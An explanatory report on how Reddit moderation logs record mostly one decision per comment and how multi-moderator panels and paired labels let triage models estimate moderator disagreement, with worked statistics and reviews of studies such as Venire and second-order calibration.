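# Training moderation triage models on one label per case: the performance gap and how panel decisions can close it

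## Moderation queues, panels and the model that sorts cases

Content moderation means deciding which posts and comments may stay on an online platform. Facebook and TikTok do it centrally, with automated filters and contracted staff who apply one set of rules to everyone. Reddit leaves most of it to its users. The site is divided into discussion communities (subreddits), each with its own rules and a team of unpaid moderators who enforce them.

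Moderators on the same team sometimes read a rule differently, so the decision on a borderline comment can depend on who sees it first. Having several moderators vote would reduce this dependence, but votes take time, so the team has to choose which comments to vote on. A machine-learning model can help with that choice by predicting whether moderators would agree on a comment. For most teams, the only ready source of training examples is the log of their own past decisions. It mostly contains one moderator's decision per comment, so it rarely shows whether a colleague would have made the same one.

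### One comment, one moderator

On the subreddit r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Rule 2 bans rudeness and hostility towards other users. Suppose one member calls another a Marxist during a heated argument, and the second member reports the comment.

The comment now appears in the moderation queue, or modqueue, a shared list of items awaiting a moderator. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about how they use it. Items can come from user reports, Reddit's own spam detection, or AutoModerator, a tool that matches text against patterns a community has written. In 2026 Reddit began to use language models as well. Its optional Rules Hub checks whether a post violates the intent of a subreddit's rule, and moderators choose whether the tool flags suspected violations for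 review or removes them outright. More than 700 communities had tested it by August, according to Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*.

A moderator opens the queue and reads a comment. The text alone is often not enough to decide the case, and over 84% of the moderators whom Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed leave the queue at least sometimes to check the surrounding thread, the user's history or earlier decisions. Some ask a colleague, typically on the chat service Discord. The moderator then presses "approve" to keep the comment up or "remove" to take it down, and either choice clears it from the queue. Several respondents found this annoying because they still wanted to lock the thread or ban the user. It also means that a colleague who works through the queue an hour later will normally not see the comment.

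An entry remains in the moderation log, the subreddit's record of who approved or removed what, and when. apraw's *Subreddit Moderation*, the documentation of a programming library for reading Reddit's data, treats each log entry as a moderator's action on a specific item. The log now shows a single moderator's name and decision for the Marxist comment.

### The same comment before a panel

Venire is a research system that adds a panel to the queue, so that several moderators can vote on such a comment and the majority decides. The name comes from the legal term for summoning jurors. The system's developers posted their study in 2024 and published it in October 2025.

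The first moderator can still decide alone, and for most comments probably will. If the comment looks borderline, the moderator can start a panel instead. Venire helps with this choice by showing a chart of each team member's predicted likelihood of removing the comment. If the moderator declines to start a panel, a pop-up recommends one when the model predicts either that neither removing nor keeping the comment would get a 70% majority of the team, or that at least 80% of the team would disagree with the decision the moderator has just entered. The moderator may ignore the advice.

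Once a panel starts, the comment stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted. Nobody sees the other votes before casting their own. When the last vote is in, the majority's choice takes effect and the case moves to a list of resolved cases, where the team can review it. Moderators can explain their reasoning in a chat window attached to each case.

The developers had also sketched a design in which a moderator could leave a non-binding suggestion for the next one. Five of the moderators they interviewed preferred the formal vote and one preferred the suggestion. Hidden votes are also better for training because they record separate judgements, whereas a moderator who follows a colleague's suggestion may only be repeating it.

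Six moderators then tried the finished system on a sandboxed queue of real r/ChangeMyView comments, and all six started panels when they were unsure. The Marxist comment is adapted from one of those sessions, in which the tester remarked that some people would not mind the description and others would take it as a plain insult. The trial was small, and the moderators were pretending to be new recruits, so it is weak evidence of how a working team would behave after six months.

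### Labels and scores

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer that a model learns to reproduce. Here it is one person's decision, "remove" or "approve", on one case. An ordinary queue tends to produce one label per case (singly labelled data), while a panel produces labels from two or more people on each case (multiply labelled data).

Ordinary logs also contain some cases with more than one label. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that AutoModerator removed because of a word filter, one moderator restored, and another moderator removed again. This comment has two conflicting human labels. Counting log entries is not enough to find such cases, because several entries by one person record only one person's opinion. One moderator surveyed by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan complained of up to three entries for the same piece of content.

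A team would like to know a comment's removal share, *p*, which is the fraction of the team that would remove it. If 16 of 20 moderators would remove the Marxist comment, *p* is 0.8. Finding *p* directly would require asking all 20, so a model has to estimate it. The estimate is the predicted majority score, *M*. Venire's model calculates *M* by predicting each moderator's decision separately and taking the fraction of predicted removals. If it predicts that 15 of the 20 would remove the comment, *M* is 0.75.

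The same predictions yield a disagreement score, *D*, the predicted chance that two randomly chosen moderators would decide the case differently. One of the two must fall on the removing side and the other on the approving side, which can happen in either order, so

*D* = 2*M*(1 − *M*).

For *M* = 0.75, *D* is 0.375. *D* is zero when the model predicts unanimity and has a maximum of 0.5 at an even split. The formula allows the same moderator to be picked twice, which matters little in a large team.

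Both scores can be used to rank cases for a panel, but the rankings differ. *D* depends only on the comment. *M*, the predicted view of the team, becomes useful once the first moderator has decided, because one can then measure the distance between *M* and that decision, with a removal counted as 1 and an approval as 0. If *M* = 0.75 and the first moderator approves the comment, the distance is 0.75 and the case goes near the top of the list. If the first moderator removes it, the distance is only 0.25. *D* is 0.375 either way. A triage model is a model that ranks cases by how much they would gain from a panel, using either method.

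Using a model's own uncertainty in place of *D* would be a mistake, because a classifier may assign high confidence to the label "abusive" for a joke that divides human readers evenly. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's confidence can even rise with human disagreement, so a team relying on it would miss satire, reclaimed slurs and coded language, the material that most needs human judgement. The disagreement in that paper is among the raters of one public dataset, Civil Comments, and other communities may disagree about different things. Still, the advice to check any triage signal against real human disagreement seems sound.

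Decision consistency is how often the final decision matches what the majority of all raters would have decided. If five people rate each of ten comments, and the final decision agrees with the majority on eight of them, consistency is 80%. It does not measure whether the majority interpreted the rule correctly.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, when it predicts a 0.7 chance that a moderator will remove a comment, the moderator should do so in about 70 of 100 such cases. Calibration matters for Venire because its pop-ups depend on fixed cut-offs of 70% and 80%, so its developers adjusted the model's raw scores on held-out cases.

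AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures only how well a model ranks cases. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose the positive cases are two contested comments with disagreement scores of 0.45 and 0.30, and the negative cases are two clear ones with scores of 0.35 and 0.10. The contested comment has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but would not change the AUROC. This would be a problem for a team that uses score cut-offs, but not for one that sends the top tenth of its queue to panels.

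### What a panel of three changes

How much does a panel improve on a single moderator? Take a comment that most of a large team would remove, so that *p* is above one half, and draw moderators at random. One moderator matches the majority with probability *p*. A panel of three matches it if all three vote to remove, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The sum is

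3*p*² − 2*p*³.

For comments that most of the team would approve, the same formula holds with 1 − *p* in place of *p*.

If the first two moderators agree, they already form a majority, so the panel needs a third vote only to break a tie. The average number of votes per case is then 2 plus the probability that the first two disagree.

| Removal share *p* | One moderator matches the majority | Panel of three matches it | Gain | Average votes |
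|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.575 | 0.025 | 2.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.718 | 0.068 | 2.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.896 | 0.096 | 2.32 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.993 | 0.043 | 2.10 |

The gain is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1), which peaks when *p* is about 0.79. A panel helps most when a clear majority of the team disagrees with a sizeable minority, because it can outvote a dissenter who happened to reach the comment first. When the team is split almost evenly, each vote is close to a coin toss, so three votes will not reliably show what the majority thinks. Such a case may still deserve a panel, since the split may show that the rule needs rewriting.

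The arithmetic assumes that moderators vote independently, which is a good reason for Venire to hide the votes. It also assumes a large team. If four moderators in a team of five would remove a comment, any panel of three includes at least two of them, so it always reaches the majority's decision, whereas the formula gives a probability of only 0.896. Small teams are common. Of the subreddits moderated by Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's respondents, 59% have between two and ten moderators, and a team of two cannot fill a panel of three.

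The Marquis de Condorcet did this kind of calculation in 1785 for voters facing a question with a correct answer. The question of whether "Marxist" is an insult has no such answer, so a panel can only bring the decision closer to what the whole team would say.

### Why a team cannot vote on everything

One moderator whom Venire's developers interviewed said that in an ideal world every post would go through a panel. But universal panels would more than double the number of decisions a team has to make, as the last column of the table shows. The work is already heavy. In Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey, 34 moderators reported spending more than ten hours a week on it, and one described a backlog that almost never clears. Generative AI has added to the load because moderators now also try to keep out machine-written posts. Gilbert, a researcher who moderates the history forum AskHistorians,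 calls this job "as grueling as it is fraught" in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026).

Delay is another drawback. Another of Venire's interviewees pointed out that if a verdict takes three days, the discussion has moved on and the answer hardly matters. A third, who had a full-time job and a child, doubted that consensus was always worth the effort.

Most comments do not need a panel. Alipour and colleagues examined 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits and found that about one case in seven was disputed, meaning that two or more moderators, human or automated, took opposing actions. The figure may be raised by the choice of communities, which were mostly political or otherwise controversial, but it is also lowered by leaving out disagreements that nobody acted on.

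A good triage model can achieve higher consistency than universal panels with fewer votes. For comments with *p* = 0.8, a model that always predicted the majority's side correctly would call a panel only when the first moderator voted against that side, which happens in 20% of cases. The other two moderators would both have to side with the majority to overturn the first decision, which they would do 64% of the time. Consistency would rise from 0.80 to 0.928, with an average of 1.36 votes per case. Sending every case to a panel takes an average of 2.32 votes and gives a consistency of only 0.896, because universal panels occasionally overturn a first decision that matched the majority. With a model that good, the team could skip the vote and adopt the prediction. Real models make mistakes, however, and Venire uses *M* to summon more people and leaves the verdict to them. How much a team can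 reduce the number of votes this way depends on how well its model estimates *M*, and therefore on the labels in its log.

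## Why moderation records hold one decision per case

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes real moderation logs as "largely singly-labeled". The main cause is that a decision removes the comment from the queue. The comment then gets a second decision only if somebody looks up the first, and moderators have few reasons to do that.

### How second opinions go unrecorded

The volume of comments is one obstacle to recording several decisions per case. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, collected about 441,000 comments from that subreddit in twelve weeks of 2021, which is more than 5,000 a day for a team of 19 moderators. Not all of them needed a decision, but a team that busy is unlikely to revisit comments it has already dealt with. One of the eight moderators whom Venire's developers interviewed compared the job to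 "factory work".

Moderators also seldom see what their colleagues decide. An r/ChangeMyView moderator told the developers that when someone makes a decision, the others are "very rarely" even aware of it. Another tried to audit new recruits' actions and found it "a bit of a slog" because Reddit has no good tools for it.

Even a moderator who notices a doubtful decision may leave it alone. One interviewee's team tries to back up its moderators when others disagree with them, and another interviewee thought that whoever does most of the work should make the decisions. The log entry looks the same whether a colleague agreed with the decision, disagreed and kept quiet, or never saw it.

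Moderators sometimes get second opinions that never reach the log. Five of the eight interviewees recalled asking for advice on Discord, for example. If the moderator who handled the Marxist comment had done this, two people would have judged the case, but only the one who pressed the button would appear in the log. Formal second votes are less common. Two interviewees described rules that require several moderators to vote, and on r/ChangeMyView two moderators must approve certain post removals.

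Most interviewees believed that disagreements were rare on their teams. Some had plausible reasons, such as a very small team or simple rules. But people who don't see each other's decisions would believe this even if disagreements were common, and as long as they believe it, they will see little need for second opinions.

### What a large public log contains

Eight interviews are too few to establish how common single decisions are, but Alipour and colleagues assembled log data that can be used to measure this for the 24 subreddits that had agreed to publish their logs. Over five years, moderators and bots on these subreddits approved or removed about 3.7 million comments in 4,272,178 separate actions.

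That is an average of only 1.15 actions per comment. Counting one action for each comment leaves about 570,000 extra actions. If each extra action were on a different comment, just over 15% of the comments would have two actions. Some comments have three or more, so fewer comments have extra actions, and at least about 84% have exactly one.

Often a bot took the only action on a comment. Bots took 44.1% of all actions, leaving about 2.39 million for humans. Even if every human action fell on a different comment, about 1.3 million comments, or roughly 35%, would have no human decision. The split between bots and humans is approximate because Alipour and colleagues identified bots by strings such as "auto" and "bot" in usernames. A model trained on the whole log would therefore learn partly to imitate a word filter.

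At most roughly one case in thirteen is disputed, not one in seven. The higher figure comes from Alipour and colleagues, who divided the 578,251 actions in disputed cases by the total number of *actions* and got 13.54%. A dispute takes at least two actions, so there can be at most about 289,000 disputed cases, which is under 8% of the comments.

Few of these disputes are between two people. In 87% of the disputed sequences, a bot acted first and a human last, and in 93% of those, a human approved the content directly after the bot removed it. On one subreddit, for example, AutoModerator removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because a filter meant to block transgender topics matched the letters "tren". A moderator who restores such a comment is correcting the filter, and that approval is the comment's first human label.

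Alipour and colleagues also write that 53.86% of disputed cases involve only human moderators. This is hard to reconcile with the 87%. An all-human dispute has to begin and end with a human, and only 7.79% of the disputed sequences do. The larger figure is probably the share of actions in disputed cases that humans took. If every sequence had exactly two actions, humans would have taken half of the actions in the bot-to-human sequences, all of those in the human-to-human ones, and half of those in the 0.73% that run from a human to a bot:

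0.87/2 + 0.0779 + 0.0073/2 ≈ 0.52.

A few longer sequences with extra human actions would raise this to 54%.

The study's seniority analysis gives a more direct count. It uses 11,587 pairs of opposing actions by two different people on the same item, equal to about 0.3% of the number of comments. The true figure is probably higher, because the analysis required the date each moderator joined, and Alipour and colleagues had dates for only 465 of the 783 human moderators. But even if they missed two thirds of the pairs, people would have contradicted each other on fewer than 1% of comments.

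Some single human labels are also not judgements of the individual comment. Almost 40% of the comments entered the log because a moderator had acted on the whole thread, and someone who takes down a thread of 200 comments has not decided that each one breaks a rule. It is unclear whether the percentage refers to the entire log, as in the paper's discussion, or only to the roughly 594,000 comments with a readable reason attached, which the analysis covers.

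These subreddits are not typical. They volunteered for public logging, and each needed at least 250 disputed cases that ended in removal and 250 that ended in approval. That minimum excludes quiet communities, where second decisions are probably even rarer. The data stop at the end of November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they do not cover the language-model tools Reddit has since introduced.

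### Why a reversal is not a second vote

The few comments on which one moderator reversed another are of limited use for learning about disagreement, because they include only cases where the moderators disagreed.

Suppose two moderators judging the same comments separately would disagree on 20% of them. The team decides 1,000 comments, and colleagues happen to see 50 of the decisions. They disagree with ten, reverse six of those, and leave the other four in place out of loyalty. The log doesn't show that colleagues agreed with 40 decisions. It contains two human decisions for only six comments, and each pair conflicts. The disagreement rate is therefore 100% among comments with two decisions and 0.6% across the whole log, both far from 20%.

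The six are also not a random sample of contested comments. Moderators choose which decisions to revisit, perhaps because a user complained. They may also come across approvals more easily than removals, since an approved comment stays visible to other moderators and to users, who can report it again, while a removed one is mostly hidden. This might be why the first action was an approval in 69% of disputes where a human acted first, but it might also be because moderators approve more comments than they remove.

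The second moderator can usually see the first decision, too, which makes it easy to defer. The technology news site Slashdot once had a "meta-moderation" system, in which moderators reviewed each other's decisions. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues cite an analysis that found reviewers considered 92% of the decisions fair. The other 8% is well below the disagreement rates that researchers have found when moderators judge comments separately. Part of the difference must come from the question reviewers were asked, since a moderator can consider a decision fair even if they wouldn't have made it themselves.

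Finally, moderators who reverse a decision have, on average, been on the team longer than those who made it. The average difference across the 11,587 pairs was 51 days (95% confidence interval 37 to 65). Alipour and colleagues take this as evidence that experts correct less competent peers. The gap is statistically clear but small, given that some of the moderators had joined as early as 2012, and seniority does not prove that the second decision was better. But even a slight tilt towards senior moderators is a bias in a model meant to predict the whole team, and treating the last action as the correct label makes it worse.

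Reversals cannot be used to estimate how often moderators disagree, but they are useful for finding examples of real disagreement. Language models perform worse on disputes between humans than on undisputed human decisions.

### How often moderators disagree when asked separately

Measuring disagreement properly requires two moderators to judge the same comment without seeing each other's answers. The share of comments on which they differ estimates the average of 2*p*(1 − *p*), the quantity that the disagreement score *D* is meant to predict for each comment. When Koshy, Choi and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2024, they knew of only two studies that had tried to measure disagreement directly. Both studies also compared the new answers with what had happened to the comments on Reddit.

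| Study | Two moderators asked separately | Moderator asked in the study against the original outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and colleagues | 23% disagreed | 28% disagreed |
| Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues | 14% disagreed | 26% disagreed |

The first is *Understanding Human and Predictive Moderation of Online Science Discourse* (Lucas, Alm and Bailey, 2019), which combined a survey of moderators with a labelling task. A related thesis, *Understanding prediction of low-quality comments in online science discourse* (Lucas, 2019), identifies the setting as Reddit's science community. According to Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 222 comments received two labels, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, so the moderators were a little under halfway between the two. They agreed on 77% of comments, and a kappa of 0.46 implies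 that they would have agreed on about 57% by chance because one answer was more common than the other.

In the second study, Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues asked four of the 19 r/ChangeMyView moderators to review 134 old comments and mark any rules each one broke. Two moderators labelled each comment and, with a few deliberate exceptions, neither had handled it before.

Published figures for the resulting disagreement rate conflict. *Venire* gives 16% in its introduction and 13% in its background section. The 2023 paper gives 14% in its results and 16% in its discussion, but never 13%. The best choice is 14%, because the results section reports it alongside the other rates for the same comments. The choice matters little, as the difference between 13% and 16% of 134 comments is about four comments. Even for a random sample of this size, the 95% confidence interval around 14% would run from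 roughly 9% to 21%.

The researchers also chose comments by category rather than at random, because they wanted to test how much context a survey needed to show. They picked 20 comments that nobody had reported or removed. For each rule, they added a few from each of several other categories, such as comments that users had reported and moderators had removed, and comments that moderators had removed without a report. The result is therefore not an estimate for the subreddit's normal queue, and Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues call it preliminary.

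*Venire* also makes a smaller error in its comparisons with the original outcomes, where it appears to swap the counts for two studies. It attributes 246 labels on 134 comments to the 2019 study and 1,020 labels on 798 comments to the 2023 study. However, the 2023 r/ChangeMyView survey had 134 comments, and if the 2019 study by Lucas and colleagues had 798, of which 222 received a second label, its total would be exactly 1,020 labels. The percentages seem to be in the right order, since the 2023 paper also gives 26%.

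On r/ChangeMyView, moderators disagreed with original decisions almost twice as often as they disagreed with each other. The two rates would be about equal if an original decision were simply one more independent opinion from the same team. The gap may exist because the original moderator could read the whole thread and look up the user's history, whereas the survey showed only the post and the parent comment. It may also exist because moderators pick their own cases in the real queue, or because the four who took the survey think more alike than the full team of 19. Ordinary users who rated the same comments before seeing the rules disagreed with the original outcome 30% of the time, only slightly more than the moderators' 26%.

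The lack of visible conflict in a log is poor evidence that a team agrees. Moderators who judged comments separately disagreed on 14% to 23% of them, while public logs contain opposing human decisions on probably less than 1%. The communities and samples differ, so the ratio of these numbers doesn't measure how many disagreements go unnoticed. But the gap is so large that sampling differences are unlikely to explain all of it.

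### Platforms that pay for repeat reviews

Large companies have the staff to collect second opinions deliberately. Facebook (2020) described CLARA (Confidence of Labels and Raters), a system it had built for cases where several reviewers judge the same item. CLARA combines their decisions, which may conflict, and estimates how certain the combined answer is. It can also use scores from machine-learning models.

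One purpose is to measure prevalence, the share of content that violates Facebook's policies. The company has reviewers check a sample of content, and their mistakes can distort the estimate. Suppose 1% of posts break the rules, and reviewers catch all of them but wrongly flag 2% of the rest. A single review of each post would put prevalence at about 3%, three times the true figure. If two reviewers had to agree before a post counted, and their mistakes were independent, the estimate would fall to about 1.04%. CLARA's statistical method is more elaborate, but the example shows why Facebook would pay for the extra reviews. The accompanying paper, *CLARA*, reports that the company also used the system to assess reviewers' performance and make their work more efficient.

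Facebook's parent company, Meta, later deployed a system called Theodon. Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty*, explain that it uses classifier scores to set each item's chance of being sampled for human review. This unequal sampling need not bias the results. If a platform reviews one in ten high-scoring posts and one in a thousand of the others, it can count each reviewed post in the first group as ten posts and each in the second as a thousand. Meta uses the combined labels to calibrate its classifiers and to measure prevalence and labeller performance.

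Meta arranges second reviews in advance and knows each item's chance of selection, so it records agreements as well as conflicts. On Reddit, by contrast, a case usually gets a second decision because somebody noticed the first and objected. A volunteer team could use Meta's sampling approach without paid reviewers by sending a small random share of its queue to a second moderator who cannot see the first decision.

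Copying *CLARA*'s statistics requires care. *CLARA* assumes that labellers follow a well-defined protocol and sometimes make mistakes, so it corrects for conflicting answers. That suits a company that enforces one set of rules everywhere. But when two r/ChangeMyView moderators disagree about whether "Marxist" is an insult, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and a triage model needs to learn that they disagreed.

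## What one label per case can and cannot reveal

An ordinary log rarely shows disagreement, and a model can't infer it from singly labelled data, however much there is. If moderators remove half of the comments that resemble the Marxist one, it doesn't follow that the team is split on such comments.

### The average and the spread

A model never has all the information about a case. Let *z* stand for the information it can use. If a model reads only the comment, *z* is at most the comment's text. Two comments with the same *z* get the same prediction, even if the team would treat them very differently.

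Each value of *z* therefore defines a group of comments that the model cannot tell apart, and the removal share *p* may vary within the group. Let *m* = E[*p* | *z*] be the average of *p* among comments with this *z*. If each comment goes to one moderator drawn at random from the team, a comment with removal share *p* has probability *p* of being labeled a removal. As the number of comments grows, the proportion of removals in the group approaches *m*, so a model can learn *m* from single labels.

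The chance that two moderators would differ on one comment is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Averaged over the group, this is

E[2*p*(1 − *p*) | *z*] = 2E[*p* | *z*] − 2E[*p*² | *z*].

The first average on the right is *m*. The second is *m*² + Var(*p* | *z*), where the variance, Var, is the average squared distance between *p* and *m*. Substituting both gives

E[2*p*(1 − *p*) | *z*] = 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2Var(*p* | *z*).

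The first term is the disagreement score *D* of a model whose *M* equals *m*. The second term corrects for differences the model misses between comments. Since a variance is never negative, *D* is either right or too high on average.

Single labels carry no information about the variance. Each label in the group is a removal with probability *m*, independently of the others, so the log looks like repeated tosses of one biased coin. *Strong identifiability and parameter learning in regression with heterogeneous response* (2022) illustrates this with a group made up of two equally common kinds of comment. If the removal share of one kind rises and that of the other falls by the same amount, the average and the distribution of single labels stay the same. For example, removal shares of 0.6 and 0.4 give the same distribution as 0.9 and 0.1, but two moderators would disagree on 48% of comments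 in the first case and 18% in the second.

Single labels do set an upper limit on the disagreement rate. The variance can be anything from zero to *m*(1 − *m*), so the true disagreement rate lies between zero and 2*m*(1 − *m*). If *m* is 0.98, the rate is at most about 4%, and the team can safely leave such comments to one person. If *m* is 0.5, the rate could be anything from zero to 50%, the whole possible range.

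This derivation ignores which moderator made each decision. Logs record this, and a model that predicts each moderator's decisions separately can partly overcome the limit.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose 1,000 comments call another user a Marxist in similar words, and the model reads only the comment. In the first scenario, the moderators disagree about the word itself. Half of them would remove any of these comments, so *p* is 0.5 for each one.

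In the second world, the moderators all agree that the word is fine if the other user has already described themselves as a Marxist, and rude otherwise. The two cases are equally likely. Anyone who opens the thread reaches the same decision, so *p* is always either 0 or 1. The model doesn't have the thread, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

In both worlds, the log contains about 500 removals and 500 approvals, with no pattern the model could detect. The model will therefore predict *M* = 0.5 and *D* = 0.5 in both. These predictions are correct in the first world, but in the second, two moderators never disagree.

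A second, independent decision on each comment separates the worlds at once:

| Two decisions on the same comment | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 25% | 50% |
| One removes, one approves | 50% | 0% |
| Both approve | 25% | 50% |

Ten label pairs would usually be enough. The chance that all ten agree in the first world is 1 in 1,024.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument with X-rays. Suppose a model gives each of many patients a 50% chance of needing a cast. Their scans may be ambiguous, or they may be a mixture of clear cases that the model cannot tell apart. One doctor's opinion per scan cannot distinguish these situations, however many scans there are, but two opinions per scan can.

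In the first situation, the team may need to rewrite the rule. In the second, giving the model the thread is better than using panels, which would waste votes on comments that everyone already agrees about.

### What each extra label adds

The proportion of comments that both moderators remove estimates E[*p*²]. Subtracting *m*² gives the variance, the only term missing from the formula for disagreement. More generally, *k* labels per case reveal the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to the *k*th power, but nothing more without further assumptions, as *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) explains.

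Two labels per comment are enough to estimate how often moderators disagree, but not how much a panel would help. For example, *p* might be 0.2 for half of the comments in one group and 0.8 for the other half. In a second group, the team might split evenly on 64% of the comments and be unanimous on the rest, half for removal and half against. In both groups, the average removal share is 0.5 and two moderators would disagree on 32% of comments. In the first group, a panel of three matches the team's majority 9.6 percentage points more often than one moderator does. In the second, a panel doesn't help, because the team is either unanimous or has no majority to match. Three labels per comment would not distinguish these groups either, but four would.

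### Predicting disagreement directly

With several labels per case, one can train a model to predict the average decision and calculate disagreement from that, or train it to predict disagreement directly. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) compared the two methods for doctors' diagnoses and proved that predicting disagreement directly has an advantage.

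In the theorem, a doctor has a full patient record and the model has only part of it, such as an image. The theorem assumes that once the full record is known, the image adds no information about the doctor's decision. It also assumes that the image leaves out something that matters, so that patients with similar images can differ in how doctors would grade them. Both assumptions fit moderation well, since most moderators at least sometimes leave the queue to look for context.

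Under these assumptions, a model that predicts disagreement directly is right on average, while one that first averages the decisions and then calculates disagreement overestimates it. This is because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is concave (it curves downwards), so its value at the average *p* is higher than the average of its values. For two possible decisions, Raghu and colleagues give the bias as 2Var(*p* | *z*), averaged over all cases.

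The theorem shows that *D* is biased, but a uniform bias would not change how *D* ranks cases. The ranking can be wrong when the variance of *p* differs between groups. In the second world, *D* is 0.5 for the Marxist comments, even though nobody disagrees about them. In a group where *p* is 0.8 for every comment, *D* is only 0.32, even though moderators disagree 32% of the time. A team using *D* would therefore send the Marxist comments to panels before the group that moderators disagree about.

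Raghu and colleagues tested both methods on photographs of the retina, which doctors had graded on a five-point scale for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Most images had one to three grades. On more than 20% of the images, the grades differed on whether the patient needed a referral. The researchers set aside 20% of patients for testing and measured how well the models identified images with high disagreement. Under their cut-off, any difference between two or three grades counted as high.

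| Model | Source of the disagreement score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Basic classifier | Calculated from predicted grades | 0.734 |
| Improved classifier | Calculated from predicted grades | 0.766 |
| Direct model | Predicted directly | 0.781 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because both models were small networks that used the same image features and trained on images with more than one grade. The direct method has a modest advantage of 0.015. Most of its lead over the basic classifier disappears once the classifier gets similar improvements.

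A second test came closer to what a panel does. Each image typically had more than ten individual grades, plus a consensus grade that three doctors had reached by discussion. The models had to predict whether the majority of the individual grades differed from the consensus. The direct models had AUROCs of 0.798 to 0.810, and the classifiers had AUROCs of 0.779 to 0.790. In a related ranking test, the direct models did about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the classifiers did about as well as one based on four.

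The gap between the methods persisted as the training set grew, as one would expect from a bias. But the direct method also did better on artificially blurred pictures, where the labels depended only on things visible to the model. Its AUROC was 0.880 against 0.758 on pictures of house numbers, and 0.853 against 0.791 on pictures of everyday objects and animals. The theorem predicts no advantage there, so part of the medical gain may have another cause.

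Both methods trained on images with several grades, so the experiments do not compare data with one label per image to data with several. The classifiers learned from the mix of grades each image had received. With the standard loss function, this is much like treating every grade as a separate example. The classifiers therefore had the extra labels but did not use information about which labels belonged to the same image.

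### Predicting pairs of decisions

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) trains models to predict both answers in a label pair. The model predicts the first answer, then is given that answer and predicts the second. If the model already had the right value of *p*, the first answer wouldn't help, because the two people answered independently. The title compares using that answer to cheating, which wouldn't help an expert. If the model has lumped different kinds of case together, the first answer does help, because it is a clue to which kind this case is.

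The size of the change gives the variance:

Var(*p* | *z*) = *m* × (chance that the second moderator removes, given that the first did − *m*).

In the second world, if one moderator removes a comment, the next will certainly remove it too. The prediction should rise from 0.5 to 1, so the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the expected disagreement is 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 0. In the first world, the prediction stays at 0.5, so the variance is zero and the expected disagreement is 0.5.

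Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if both its average and its variance are correct for each group of cases it treats alike. Ordinary calibration requires only the average to be correct. They prove that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration when predicting pairs of labels, so developers can pursue it with standard training methods once the data contain pairs.

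Their main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small images, each labelled by more than 50 people, so the researchers could check the variance estimates against something close to the true *p*. They first trained all models on a similar dataset with three labels per image. They then used half of CIFAR-10H for further training and tuning, and the other half for testing.

The competing methods received the same two labels per image as the pair models, but as separate examples. One was an ensemble of eight networks, which uses the spread of their predictions to estimate the error.

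| | Estimated squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best pair model, original images | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Ensemble, original images | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Best pair model, harder images | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble, harder images | 0.014 | 0.148 |

For the harder version, the researchers scrambled the centre of each image and added extra classes. The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled, but its estimated error did not change. Both models correctly identified the object in 94.9% of the original images, so accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

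This is better evidence for the value of pairs than the retina study, because every method used the same number of labels. But the task was recognising objects in pictures, where people's disagreements have little to do with how they interpret a rule.

### What two labels can guarantee

Halving the error in second-order calibration takes roughly four times as many label pairs. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure that uses *n* label pairs to correct an existing model's average and variance. The remaining calibration error shrinks at least as fast as (log *n*)^1.5/√*n*, up to a constant. The paper also shows that no method can estimate this error at a faster rate than 1/√*n*.

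The result holds however *p* depends on the content, but it requires adding a little random noise to the model's scores, and the guarantee covers only the noisy version. Without some such restriction, the worst-case error may not shrink to zero, no matter how many pairs one collects.

Ahdritz and colleagues avoid the noise by sorting cases into fixed groups, such as score ranges, and learning from the pairs in each. A moderation team could do a simple version of this by counting how often the two decisions conflict in each group. If the true disagreement rate in a group is 20%, about 250 randomly chosen pairs would estimate it to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Both approaches give guarantees only about averages over cases with similar scores, not about individual comments.

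Ciosek and colleagues also tested their method on 300 items about the weather, each with votes from 20 crowd workers. The task was to pick out the 5% of items on which two new workers were most likely to disagree. Their method found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, against 30.9 for the best method that corrected only the average. A ranking based on the true disagreement rates would have found 49.8. The votes were real, but the researchers constructed the model scores so that simpler methods would struggle to separate contested items from clear ones. The result shows how large the loss from ignoring the variance can be, but the typical loss is probably smaller.

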